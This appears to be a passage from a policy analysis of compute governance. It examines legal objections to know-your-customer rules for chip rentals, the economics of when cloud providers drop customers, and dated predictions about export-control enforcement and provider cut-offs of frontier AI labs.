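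The constitutional objection is weaker for billing records than for the contents of a customer's files. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, did not protect a bank's records of its customers. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone companies' records of their customers' locations, because these reveal so much about private life. A list of companies that rented 10,000 chips reveals far less. American courts would probably accept a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, though perhaps only if providers could challenge a demand for records before complying. A rule that made providers search customers' code would be much harder to defend.

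Refusing compute to unapproved models could also raise a free-speech problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government would reply that it was regulating the use of powerful machines, not the expression of ideas. No court appears to have decided whether training a model counts as speech.

Another objection is that the threshold may miss dangerous models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some small models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. They propose reviewing the threshold regularly. Lowering it would catch more dangerous models but also many more harmless customers, which would raise the cost of checking. American financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in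 2022. A compute scheme would cost a tiny fraction of that if it covered a few dozen customers, but perhaps not if it covered every university laboratory.

### A small foreign customer and a frontier lab

An intermediary weighs what it could lose by keeping a customer against what it could lose by dropping it. The Commerce Department's November rule changes this calculation when the customer is foreign.

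Suppose a company in Singapore asks a local data centre operator to rent it 1,000 H100s for a year. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $22 million, of which the operator would keep 20%, or $4.4 million. The operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the company has a hidden Chinese parent and that the US Commerce Department will find out and block the operator's next shipment of chips, which would cost the operator $200 million. The expected loss of $10 million is more than the $4.4 million it would keep, so the operator refuses the company.

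But the data centre could also spend $500,000 investigating the company. If that reduces the chance of trouble to 0.5%, the expected penalty falls to $1 million. The total cost of $1.5 million is well below the $4.4 million profit, so the data centre accepts the company. A bank that earns $5,000 a year from a small merchant can't afford such an investigation. Compute providers may therefore turn away fewer honest customers than acquirers do, if the honest ones can prove who owns them.

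A frontier lab brings in far more money. In November 2025 Microsoft and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The companies did not publish the profit margin, but if it is 20%, Microsoft would lose $6 billion in profit by ending the contract before Anthropic had used any of the computing. An official might threaten to cost Microsoft $10 billion in other business unless it dropped Anthropic. Complying would make financial sense only if Microsoft thought the official was at least 60% likely to follow through.

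This may overstate the lab's protection. When chips are scarce, Microsoft could rent the same machines to someone else. If new customers replaced 80% of the profit, Microsoft would lose only $1.2 billion, and a 12% chance of the same punishment would be enough to match that loss.

A supplier's stake in a lab may protect the lab from being cut off better than the lab's payments for compute do. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, a supplier with a 10% stake would lose nearly $10 billion if a cut-off reduced the company's value by a tenth. The supplier could replace the lab's payments by renting the chips to another customer, but that would not recover the loss on its shares.

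A binding order overrides most of these considerations. American export law, for example, allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations, and few executives would risk that for a customer.

### Four predictions

The percentages below are judgments based on the earlier cases, which are few and mostly famous. The predictions run to the end of 2027 unless stated otherwise.

*Screening by identity* will change large providers' behaviour more than Chinese companies' access to chips. Unless they have a licence, the big American cloud companies will stop renting out chips above the limit in overseas data centres to customers they know to be Chinese-owned (90% confidence). The law requires them to stop, and they can't risk losing their chip supply. Evidence that one of them had knowingly continued would refute this prediction.

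Chinese companies will still keep renting large numbers of advanced chips without licences (75%). International Business Times reported that they were rushing to secure capacity abroad before the rule appeared. They can hide behind shell companies, or rent fewer than 760 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. Splitting chips up this way makes it harder to train a large model but matters less for running a finished one. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of selling access to advanced chips to Chinese customers.

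Enforcement could prove this second prediction wrong. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A few early penalties might have the same effect on data centres. The prediction would fail if a credible estimate put unlicensed Chinese rentals below about 170,000 H100s, a quarter of the figure IAPS cites.

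If an American authority issues a legally binding order to suspend a named customer, even a frontier lab, the compute provider will comply within a week (95%). Intermediaries cut off service in all seven earlier cases where they had a legal duty to do so or plausibly believed they did. Doubts about the order's legality probably won't delay providers much. IAPS thinks it is unclear whether the law behind the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered people who only used the models online, but Anthropic turned the models off the same evening. The prediction would be wrong if a provider kept serving the customer for more than a week without permission from a court or the government.

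A lasting cutoff is less certain. A large American lab would probably regain most of the service within three months, through a court or a settlement (65%), as TikTok, Nayara and Anthropic did. If such a lab still lacked its main supplier after three months, that would count against this forecast. A small or foreign lab would have much worse prospects, especially under sanctions, which also scare off other suppliers.

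*Informal pressure on a provider* will usually fail to cut off a large lab's computing. If an official asks a provider to drop a frontier lab and no law requires it, there is an 80% chance that the provider will still be supplying most of the lab's computing six months later. The provider may well make a smaller concession, such as keeping the lab's products out of government work, as the cloud companies did with Claude in March 2026. The prediction would be wrong if a provider withdrew most of the computing within six months and its own records or testimony showed that it did so because of the request.

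This confidence isn't higher because nobody is known to have tried it, and because Pornhub lost its card payments despite its size. Credible evidence of serious crimes could also embarrass a provider into dropping a lab. A small AI company with one supplier, by contrast, will probably lose its service within a month if a powerful official demands a cutoff (70%), since seven of the eight small customers in similar positions lost theirs. Several documented refusals by providers would refute this prediction.

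*A provider's own safety objection* is the least likely cause of a cut-off. No large provider will suspend most of a frontier lab's computing on its own judgement that the lab's work is too dangerous (95%). A provider usually can't see what the lab is building, may own part of the lab, and has no legal duty to judge its work. Companies that did act on their own safety concerns, such as OctoML with Civitai and Amazon with Parler, had much smaller customers and could read or see the material in question. Microsoft acted against a large customer, the Israeli defence ministry, but only after journalists had reported what was on Microsoft's servers, and it stopped only some services.

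This prediction would be wrong if even one provider suspended a lab without a government order and publicly justified it on safety grounds. A worried provider would more likely raise the matter with the lab or tell the government, which could then issue an order. The Cloud Security Act would make it easier to tell the government by giving providers a legal way to report their suspicions.
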